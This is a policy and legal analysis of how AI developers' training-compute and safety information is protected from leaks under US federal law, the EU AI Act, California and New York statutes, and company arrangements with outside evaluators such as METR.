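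This risk can begin before anyone leaves the government. Section 710 of the Act lets the President appoint unpaid experts from industry, and the public notice of each appointment must name the expert's private employer. Most of these experts are supposed to hold advisory positions, and section 705(d) would bind them like anyone else. But a developer might reasonably hesitate to report its plans to an office that a competitor's employee advises. Section 710 also deals with officials and members of Congress who use confidential information for speculation, but that is a different danger from helping a rival build a better model.

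### Could the firm recover its losses?

Under Section 705(d), only the government can prosecute, and the firm has no right to damages. The enforcement provisions that follow it in the U.S. Code give federal courts jurisdiction over civil actions under the Act and let the President seek injunctions, but they do not create a claim for a company whose report leaks. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't help after a leak either, because it does not allow money damages.

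The best argument for compensation comes from *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret data about its pesticides. The Supreme Court held that Monsanto could not reasonably have expected secrecy for data submitted before 1972, because the law did not explicitly promise it. From 1972 to 1978, the law let companies label data as trade secrets and barred the agency from disclosing them. The Court held that this guarantee created a reasonable expectation of secrecy, and that disclosing trade secrets submitted in those years could be a taking of property for which the Constitution requires payment. After 1978, companies knew that the agency could disclose some data, so they could no longer reasonably expect those data to stay secret.

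A training report resembles Monsanto's data from the middle period, because the firm reports under an explicit statutory promise. If Congress later weakened section 705(d), firms could claim that the old promise still covered their old reports. Their claim might be stronger than Monsanto's, since Monsanto submitted its data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, and an AI developer would get nothing in return for its report. But a firm would have to show that its training compute or plans counted as a trade secret under state law. It would also have trouble if the Under Secretary had used the national-defense exception, because that exception was already in the Act when the firm reported. And a taking requires a government-authorized act, so an unauthorized leak by an official would not normally count.

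After an unauthorized leak, a firm could try a negligence or trade secret claim against the government under the Federal Tort Claims Act. The act bars claims over officials' discretionary choices, but in *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005) the appeals court in Washington let a drug maker's suit proceed after the agency posted its manufacturing secrets online. The court reasoned that officials have no discretion to disclose trade secrets unlawfully. The firm may do better to sue a rival that obtained the secret, since the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows damages against a company that knowingly acquires or uses a stolen trade secret.

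| What happens | The firm's most promising step | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| BIS plans to release the report under FOIA | Sue to stop the release | The firm must act before the release |
| The Under Secretary makes a national-defense finding | Claim compensation for a taking | The exception was in the Act all along |
| A congressional committee publishes the report | Ask the committee for secrecy beforehand | Courts will rarely intervene |
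| An official at BIS or another agency leaks it on purpose | Sue the official or the rival over trade secrets | Finding the source |
| An official releases it by mistake | Bring a tort claim against the government | Proving a breach of duty and the size of the loss |
| Hackers steal it | Sue a rival that knowingly uses it | Security budgets are probably discretionary choices |
| A former official joins a rival | Sue both over trade secrets | Proving that the official passed anything on |

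None of these claims would be quick. A firm would have to prove how much profit it lost because a competitor learned the size or date of a training run, and it would probably have to reveal more of its plans to do so.

### What happens when the Act expires

Congress has lately renewed the Defense Production Act for months at a time, and the Act now appears to expire on December 11, 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, a November 2025 law extended it from September 30, 2025 to January 30, 2026, and a December 2025 law extended it to September 30, 2026. On September 2, 2026, the President signed another stopgap, which the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) describes as extending a broad range of programs. The December 11 date comes from an August draft of the stopgap's provisions, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing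 Extensions* (2026). The version that the House took up on September 1, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), kept a division with that title, and the administration was still using the Act in October.

In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill with a longer renewal, extending the Act to September 30, 2031. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Palmer, 2026) proposed the same date in June. As of mid-August, the bill had no companion in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service.

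The power to demand reports might outlast the Act. Section 705(a) gives the President that power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", which would be until December 11, 2028. But the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists four sections that continue after the expiry date, and section 705 is not among them. On a literal reading, section 705 would expire with the Act, and so would its two-year extension. A court would probably avoid that reading because it would leave the extension with no effect.

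The promise of confidentiality is less secure, since the two-year extension appears only in the part about collecting information. Under section 706, the government can still prosecute a violation that happened before the Act expired. It would be harder to prosecute an official who leaked an old report after expiry. The firm could argue that its right to confidentiality arose when it reported, and that section 706 preserves that right. It could also cite the Act's termination clause, which preserves existing contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. But a duty to keep a secret is not obviously a contract.

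The *Wisconsin Project* decision is somewhat reassuring, because the court kept the files secret even though the export statute had also lapsed. In that case, however, the President had used emergency powers to keep the export system running, and Congress had repeatedly shown that it wanted the secrecy to continue. The Trade Secrets Act does not expire and would still make many disclosures a crime.

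Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts two such gaps in the last 40 years, one from October 1990 through August 1991 and the other from October through November 2025. BIS presumably still held the answers to its 2024 AI survey during the second gap.

### How much the promise lowers the chance of a leak

The legal promise works mainly on decisions by officials. It makes it much less likely that BIS will publish a report or hand it to a rival under FOIA, and it discourages deliberate leaks. It has little effect on carelessness and almost none on theft. Some invented annual probabilities show how much this matters:

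| How the report reaches competitors | With no legal protection | With the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Official publication, including under FOIA | 3% | 0.1% |
| Deliberate leak by an official | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Carelessness | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Theft | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 5% | 1.85% |

In the earlier example, a leak would cost the firm $1 billion, hiding would cost it $10 million, and it does not fear regulation. The promise cuts its cost of reporting from about $50.1 million to $18.6 million, but the firm still hides. Even if the promise eliminated official publication and deliberate leaks, the chance of a leak would be 1.5 percent, and the firm would report only if that chance fell to roughly 1 percent.

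Section 705(d) also accounts for only part of the improvement. Without it, Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act would still keep most training reports from rivals. Section 705(d) adds protection that doesn't depend on proving competitive harm, a penalty that covers former officials, and a better claim to compensation if the government later decides to disclose the reports.

To lower the remaining risk, BIS would have to change how it holds the information. Section 705(a) already allows officials to inspect records at a company's premises, and section 705(b) lets a company agree with the government on what its records contain instead of sending copies. If BIS read the most sensitive plans at the developer's office and took away only a short summary, it would hold much less that a careless official could misdirect or a hacker could steal.

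## Confidentiality under the AI laws and frameworks in force in 2026

Because the quarterly reports to BIS never began, section 705(d) protects few AI records beyond the answers to the agency's 2024 survey. Developers do report to the European Commission and to California, and some give federal agencies early access to their models under a voluntary framework. Of these, only the European arrangement clearly requires a firm to state its training compute.

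### What the European Union collects

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold BIS proposed. *Article 52* (European Commission, official text as amended to July 2026) requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their training compute months ahead, so they will usually have to notify the Commission before a run has finished, and sometimes before it has started.

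The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. The obvious way to show this is with an estimate of training compute and the calculation behind it.

Splitting a training run into stages might have helped a firm under the BIS proposal, but it doesn't under the Act, because the threshold applies to a model's cumulative compute. The Act's preamble counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data towards the total. Some firms have tried spreading development across several companies to obscure which one is responsible for the model. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) considers this of limited use, because the Act assigns duties according to who actually controls the model.

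Article 53 of the Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation and share it on request with the Commission's AI Office or national authorities, according to Mondaq's *Trade Secrets in the AI Era*. The documentation must cover the items listed in Annex XI, including training compute, training time and energy consumption. Developers of models with systemic risk must add their evaluation results and any red-team testing.

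The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a form for documenting training compute. Signatories report the figure to the AI Office to two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^26, but give national authorities only the order of magnitude, such as 10^26. A rival that obtained the national version would know the firm's training compute only to within a factor of ten. Companies that build products on the model don't receive the figure. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed the code.

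Signatories to the code give the AI Office their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models without redactions, unless national security law requires some, so they can't withhold information from the office to protect business secrets. They publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can first remove sensitive commercial information to keep it from competitors.

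Two other publications reveal a little about training. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. Every developer must also publish a summary of its training content, using a template that gives the amount of text only in very broad ranges. The highest range starts at 10 trillion tokens. For a model in that range, a competitor that knew the number of parameters could use the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token to calculate a minimum for training compute, but not the actual figure.

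### How the EU protects the figure

*Article 78*, the Act's confidentiality clause (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. They may request only data strictly necessary for their work, must secure it against hackers, and must delete it as soon as they no longer need it. Section 705(d) does not require security measures or deletion.

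However, the EU's promise has more exceptions. The clause defers to the EU's trade secrets directive, which protects journalists and people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Developers also cannot stop authorities from exchanging information to issue warnings, or the Commission from sharing confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to keep it secret.

A competitor with an office in the EU could also request the documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's closest equivalent of FOIA. The Commission must refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an "overriding public interest" in disclosure. EU courts presume that releasing the files of cartel investigations would cause such harm, but it is unclear whether they would presume this about AI Act files. Without that presumption, a firm may have to explain exactly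 what harm it expects, whereas a firm relying on section 705(d) doesn't have to prove any harm. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), the Court of Justice let the EU's medicines agency release a company's clinical study report because the company had not explained the expected harm concretely enough.

The AI Act sets no criminal penalty for an official who leaks a training report, but the EU's founding treaties forbid officials to disclose business secrets, even after they leave their jobs, and the Commission can discipline those who do. The treaties also require the EU to compensate people for damage its institutions cause, which gives firms a clearer route to damages than section 705(d) does. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay half the losses of an informant because the Commission had handed over documents that let the drug company Hoffmann-La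 Roche identify him. An AI developer would find its losses harder to prove, since it would have to show how much business it lost because a rival learned the size of a training run.

A firm may also fear the Commission itself, whose enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models through direct access and restrict their sale. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or giving misleading answers.

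These fines could reach $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. In the earlier example, a firm that expected follow-on regulation to cost it $15 million would hide even if confidentiality were perfect, because hiding cost it only $10 million. A 1 percent chance of the maximum fine would add $6 million to the cost of hiding, which is enough to make that firm report. Hiding also benefits the firm less because the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk without any notification.

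The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the rules for many high-risk AI systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, finds that the law rolled back nothing already in force. The duty to notify the Commission therefore still applies. The amendments also expand the enforcement role of the AI Office, which reads the documentation, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

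### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, but does not require them to disclose how many operations they used. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

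Every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The state's Attorney General, who enforces the law, might therefore obtain the redacted passages in an investigation.

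Large developers also send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These are probably the most valuable documents to a rival, because they could reveal that an unreleased model exists and what it can do. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know and protect the summaries from unauthorized access. SB 53 also exempts the summaries from the California Public Records Act, so a competitor can't obtain them by request and the developer doesn't have to prove that they contain trade secrets.

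The exemption prevents disclosure in response to public requests, but state officials may still forward reports of serious safety incidents to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies and the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, but the decision is theirs. SB 53 sets no special penalty for an official who leaks.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, and doesn't require them to report a model's training compute. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for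 most incidents. New York's public-records law lets agencies withhold a company's commercial information if release would cause "substantial injury" to its competitive position. This test resembles the federal one that the US Supreme Court rejected in 2019, and a firm has to show more to meet it than it would under an automatic exemption.

The RAISE Act also creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which could eventually ask developers for more information, including about compute. For now, the most effective protection for training compute figures in either state is that the law doesn't require firms to report them, so officials have no figures to leak.

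### The federal framework

In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order does not list training compute as a factor in that decision or ask developers to report it.

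A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", outside organizations that the developer and the government choose together for early access. This could expose more than a training report would, because someone who can use an unreleased model doesn't have to guess its abilities from its training compute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says participants may also face more probing questions about architecture, training data and red-team results. It also warns that keeping sensitive details about many models together in federal systems could attract hackers.

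The order makes access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection", along with limits on use and disclosure. This wording is broader than section 705(d), which does not mention cybersecurity or restrict how officials use a report. But the order lets agencies decide what is "appropriate", and its closing provisions deny companies any right to enforce the order in court. The President could also change the order at any time, whereas only Congress can repeal section 705(d).

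Section 705(d) would not cover what a firm provides under the framework, because the firm provides it voluntarily. An official who leaked a firm's secrets could still face prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act, which protects business secrets even when a firm supplies them voluntarily. If the firm and the government signed a nondisclosure agreement, the firm might also be able to sue for breach of contract, which would be a better remedy than section 705(d) offers. Whether the framework includes such agreements is not public.

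It is also unclear who else, in government or outside it, can see what developers share. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, it was still unresolved in October whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. Trusted partners are a more immediate concern for a firm that fears rivals. If a cloud company that trains its own models gets early access because it runs critical infrastructure, a competitor will be testing the developer's model before the public can.

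In June, news emerged that the Trump administration had asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments, according to *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026). Hickok objects that this leaves the public unable to judge the government's decisions. A developer worried about competitors might welcome the request, since rivals could also read published assessments.

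### The lawsuit over the framework

The government has also kept the framework itself secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials had completed it at the beginning of August, but that the White House had no plans to publish it and only a select group of companies would know the details. An official acknowledged that the framework wasn't classified but said this did not oblige the government to "broadcast" it.

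Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) challenged this secrecy in court. The nonprofit filed FOIA requests with four agencies, including BIS, on August 7 and sued them on September 1. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of participants, the terms of their participation, and the legal authority for the program. It said it was not asking for the classified tests that determine which models the framework covers.

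The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released 132 pages in September, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that two senior technology officials were involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the government agreed to produce the main documents. But on October 30 the government declined to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

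This time the government withheld 30 records, totaling 60 pages, in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the index that the government supplied to justify this:

| Withheld records | Pages | FOIA exemptions the government used |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework | 7 | National security (1), another statute (3), internal deliberations and legal advice (5) |
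| A draft executive order discussing legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice (5) |
| 28 messages to AI labs about trusted partners | 46 | National security (1), another statute (3), confidential business information (4) |

The first 14 pages contain the government's own rules and legal thinking. Withholding them does not protect any firm's trade secrets, and the government did not claim that it does. Only the 46 pages of messages involve company data, because the government drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists the labs had submitted. Nothing in the index suggests that the records describe training compute or plans for future runs.

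The case is therefore weak evidence of how a court would treat a rival's request for a training report, but it does show that this administration will fight to withhold information that came from AI companies. As of early November, no court had ruled on whether the administration can withhold it.

The government's argument for Exemption 4 looks stronger than its arguments for Exemptions 3 and 1, because customer lists are a typical example of the business information that Exemption 4 protects. For Exemption 3, the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects technical details of hacking threats and defenses that companies share with it. A customer list doesn't obviously fit that description. Exemption 1 covers only properly classified documents, which is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified.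 Agencies can sometimes classify a document after someone requests it, but a senior official has to supervise the decision.

The 2015 cybersecurity law would be a useful model for training reports, even though it doesn't cover them. It bars governments from using threat information that companies share to regulate those companies' lawful activities, except to develop cybersecurity rules. A similar limit on how governments use training reports would make firms less likely to face regulation because of what they reported. The cybersecurity law is also temporary. It lapsed for about six weeks in 2025, and Protect Democracy noted that the Senate's stopgap bill would extend it only to December 11, 2026. But the law preserves the protection for information that companies shared before it expired, which section 705(d) does not clearly do.

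Keeping the rules secret can make firms less willing to share confidential information. A developer outside the select group can't read the confidentiality terms before it starts talking to the government, or check whether a competitor got better ones. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of using its regulatory power to set companies against each other. Protect Democracy is a party to the lawsuit, but a developer that found the accusation plausible would have reason to fear officials who were helping a rival, even if no report ever leaked. Publishing the standard terms would address some of this worry without exposing any company's data.

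### Where a firm that fears rivals is safest

| Regime | Does the firm have to give its training compute? | What protects information the firm submits | Who could still release or share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Duties of secrecy, security and deletion | The Commission, for example where the public interest overrides commercial harm |
| California SB 53 | No | Exemption from public-records requests for safety filings | State officials, who can forward incident reports within government |
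| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | Public-records exemption where release would cause competitive injury | State agencies, if they find no such injury |
| Executive Order 14409 | Not stated | Unpublished confidentiality terms and the Trade Secrets Act | Unknown |
| Section 705(d), for comparison | If BIS asks | Secrecy with criminal penalties | The head of BIS, after a national-defense finding |

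A firm that fears only that its training compute will leak to rivals is safest in California and New York, which do not collect the figure. California also strongly protects the summaries of internal risks that it does collect. The EU protects the compute figure best among the regimes that now collect it, mainly because it limits what officials can request and how long they can keep it. Section 705(d) would deter a deliberate leak more strongly but does less to prevent carelessness or theft.

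The federal framework offers the least protection that an outsider can verify. Its unpublished terms may be stronger than outsiders can tell, and the companies that have read them can judge them better. Developers can also decline to take part, at least in principle. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with the export-control directive on its newest models, according to Protect Democracy. A developer that remembers this may share an unreleased model even if it doubts that the government will keep its secrets.

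## What firms have told regulators and evaluators they fear

Two episodes show what AI companies ask for when outsiders want to examine their training runs. In October 2024, developers and trade groups commented on the BIS proposal. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with outside evaluators over what the evaluators could see and publish.

### What the commenters asked BIS to change

Anthropic wanted BIS to collect reports twice a year instead of quarterly, according to Bullock. It also wanted more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions, and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI went further, asking BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security and to use it solely to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI".

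Three trade groups submitted comments on October 11, the deadline: the Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), which has nearly 400 member companies; CCIA, an internet and telecoms lobby, in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*; and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents American business in general. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser and supports open-source AI, also commented.

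| Commenter | How often to report | Workload and deadlines | Secrecy | Questions and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice a year | More time for answers | Secure handling | Changes to some definitions |
| OpenAI | None that Bullock mentions | None that Bullock mentions | None that Bullock mentions | Standard questions, and a limit on use |
| SIIA | Once or twice a year | 333 hours per company is too low | No email, isolated storage, less data, clarity about FOIA | Fewer questions, and consultation on changes |
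| CCIA | Once or twice a year | 333 hours is far too low; 60 days for answers | Secure submission, stated security rules, less data, explicit FOIA exemption | Open consultation on the questions |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Once a year | 333 hours is too low | Confidentiality, secure storage, FOIA exemption | Clearer guidance |
| Mozilla | No request | A clearer definition of "planned" | No request | More questions, and sharing of threat information |

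Four of the six asked BIS to require fewer reports and to protect them better. All three trade groups brought up FOIA. Only OpenAI is known to have asked for a limit on what BIS could do with the answers.

The trade groups' first concern was the workload. CCIA wrote that the figure of 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the time and resources involved. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed its members and listed the teams that would have to contribute, from those who run the computing infrastructure to those who forecast customers' demand for computing power. None of the three groups offered its own figure. The Chamber also took 333 hours to be the most that BIS expected any company to spend, but the figure is the lowest average that fits the BIS estimate.

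Even at ten times the BIS estimate, reporting would cost a company only about $670,000 a year. Renting the 100,000 H100 chips needed for a month-long run at the reporting threshold would cost about $144 million, at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule, likewise arguing that compliance would cost very little compared with the models themselves.

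The trade groups may have emphasized the paperwork burden because agencies have to invite comments on their paperwork estimates, which makes this an easy complaint to file. Fewer reports would also reveal less. Under the quarterly schedule, a run planned well in advance would appear in two notices before it began. If companies reported twice a year, it would appear in one. If they reported once a year and still covered only the next six months, about half of all runs would begin before BIS heard of them. Later disclosure would suit a firm that feared leaks, because old plans are less useful to rivals, but also one that feared regulation, because BIS would have less time to react, so it is hard to infer a motive from the request for fewer reports.

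### Their requests for secrecy

SIIA was the most specific about security. It objected to email, even with an encrypted attachment and the password sent separately, since someone who broke into the inbox would have both. It suggested that BIS might copy the web portals through which software makers certify their security practices to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It also wanted BIS to keep the answers in an isolated environment that would make them hard to copy out. CCIA wanted BIS to write its security rules into the regulation. Both groups asked for *data minimization*, collecting no more than the purpose requires.

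The U.S. Chamber of Commerce discussed confidentiality in two sentences near the end of its letter, one of which asked BIS to make the reports confidential. BIS had already promised to do so in the Federal Register. CCIA knew about the promise and cited section 705, but still wanted the rule to declare the reports exempt from FOIA. An agency can't create a FOIA exemption by regulation, so the declaration would only have committed BIS to its own reading of section 705(d). A firm might value that commitment because no well-known ruling settles how to read the section. The request could equally be one that trade groups make whenever the government collects business data.

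None of the three groups named competitors as the threat. SIIA wrote about a "malicious actor" and pointed to recent breaches of government-held information, so it seems to have had hackers in mind. CCIA wanted to protect "proprietary information with potential security implications", which could mean keeping it from rivals, spies or both. Fear of competitors may also lie behind the groups' requests about FOIA, since a rival could file a FOIA request.

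SIIA had been more direct in January 2024, in comments on a different BIS rule, on export controls. SIIA (2024) argued that cloud customers usually have legitimate business reasons not to share details of their models with anyone, including their cloud provider, and that the vast majority don't share them. SIIA wanted to spare cloud companies from having to report on their customers, so it had a reason to stress their secrecy. If it was right, though, a cloud company that also trains its own models may know how many machines a rival is renting without knowing much about what the rival is training.

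BIS also prompted much of this by asking for comments on frequency, storage and thresholds, as Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* explains. SIIA and CCIA arranged their comments around these topics, so a comment about storage doesn't show that storage is what worries their members most.

### Which motives the comments fit

A firm that mainly fears leaks can be expected to accept confidential reporting and negotiate over security. If it is more worried about regulation, it will probably resist reporting and negotiate over the thresholds, the questions asked and how the answers are used. No leading developer that commented opposed mandatory reporting itself. Anthropic's requests therefore seem to reflect some worry about leaks and a wish for less paperwork.

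OpenAI's requests look more like fear of regulation than fear of competitors. Its proposed limit on how BIS could use the reports took its wording from Executive Order 14110, which gave their purpose as the availability of safe, reliable and effective AI. The limit would have made it harder for BIS to use a report in an export-control decision. It would have done less to prevent new safety rules, because "safe" is a broad word. A company worried about competition might have asked for the same limit, since it would also have stopped officials from using OpenAI's plans in negotiations with a rival.

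SIIA asked BIS to change the survey questions. It wanted BIS to consider whether a company had the right safety measures in place "rather than focusing on the concept of a 'pause'", which implies that the January 2024 survey asked companies about pausing development or deployment. It also wanted the questions to reflect that outside evaluators can't usually decide whether a model is suitable for release. Once a company has told a regulator when it would pause, the regulator can hold it to the answer. The request about pausing is therefore better evidence of a fear of regulation than any complaint about hours, although SIIA may just have thought the questions were badly designed.

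Mozilla came closest to raising follow-on regulation openly. It reminded BIS that it had earlier warned against export controls on open-source AI, though it acknowledged that the proposal did not directly discuss them. Yet it encouraged BIS to ask companies for more information, such as about their training data and tests for bias, so a fear of regulation evidently doesn't always make an organization want the government to know less. Mozilla also had little to lose from a leak, since it favors publishing AI work and the $30 million it was investing in AI research and development would pay for about a fifth of the month of chip rental in the example above.

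Mozilla also wanted BIS to share what it learned about cyber threats and vulnerabilities with other AI companies and open-source developers. Sharing a weakness learned from one company's report could violate section 705(d) if it identified the company. It would have been hard to write one rule that provided both the openness Mozilla wanted and the secrecy the trade groups wanted.

None of the trade groups asked BIS to drop planned runs from the reports, although that would have helped a firm that feared rivals. BIS could not have agreed, because the executive order required companies to report their plans. BIS could have raised the thresholds, which would have freed some of the trade groups' members from reporting altogether, but none of the groups asked for that either. Mozilla, however, asked BIS to review the thresholds every six months so that smaller developers wouldn't have to report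 as the technology advanced.

The trade groups' comments are poor evidence about any particular developer. BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, so nearly all of SIIA's members would have had nothing to report. A letter that hundreds of companies can accept will tend to emphasize complaints they all share, such as paperwork.

The developers' own comments have a different weakness, which is that some developers may have supported the rule for political reasons. Twelve days before the deadline, California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter AI safety bill. A developer that wanted to prevent similar bills had good reason to welcome a mild federal rule, whatever it thought about reporting.

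### The dispute over outside evaluators

The 2026 negotiations are better evidence in one respect, because journalists learned what the companies had sought in private. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Both companies planned to let evaluators examine models in more depth. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe a model during training and talk to the staff. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what they should see or how they should report it.

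By October the two companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. One of them described two safeguards under discussion. AI company employees would observe the evaluators at work, and nobody embedded at one company could work at another at the same time.

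The ban on evaluators working at two companies at once is stronger evidence that firms fear leaks to competitors, because it would directly reduce the chance of secrets reaching a rival but would do little for a company that only wanted to avoid bad publicity or new rules. An evaluator could still move to the rival a month later. Having employees watch the evaluators is harder to interpret, because it could stop someone from copying files but could also discourage staff from speaking frankly.

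A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what an evaluator needs in order to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a company regards as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, a sharp increase in training compute may help an evaluator explain why a model has become more capable, but it also shows a competitor how much it would have to spend to keep up.

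Stan (2026) reports the companies' replies in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It said it reviewed and approved reports only from new firms, while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

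Anthropic's distinction makes sense if it fears leaks, because newcomers are more likely to publish something sensitive by mistake. It also gives the company the most control over evaluators who have not yet built a reputation. Both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, Reuters' sources said, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. According to one contract Reuters saw, the AI companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the companies' consent, so some companies apparently accept much less control.

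A company might worry about investors, as well as rivals and regulators, reading an evaluator's findings. Reuters notes that the AI companies were seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings. A company could call a finding a trade secret when it was worried about its share price.

### What Anthropic showed METR and withheld from others

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publicly share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or was "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". It said it would instead give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and conclusions.

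Anthropic had already begun to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to its employees'. Six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions but kept the right to redact sensitive details.

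Anthropic, a leading developer, says directly that it keeps its training compute from the public for commercial reasons while letting selected outsiders see such information. Its choice of outsiders suggests that its fear of rivals has limits. Faculty, which leads one of the evaluations, is the AI business of Accenture. Accenture is a consulting firm that helps other companies adopt AI, presumably including models made by Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing open models.

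METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October and reviewed data that included training compute figures, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but it found some of that material hard to describe without giving it away.

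Anthropic had previously shown METR five passages that it removed from the public version of its February 2026 risk report. METR drew on them in its review of the report, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

What METR was able to publish suggests that Anthropic feared competitors. METR estimated that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In a separate assessment of the company's August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company that mainly wanted to avoid regulation would have tried to keep both findings quiet.

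However, Anthropic may be an unusual case. Amodei was publicly asking for AI legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and evidence of rapid progress strengthens the case for such laws. The findings therefore don't show how Anthropic would treat a conclusion that damaged its position, and show nothing about companies that oppose new laws.

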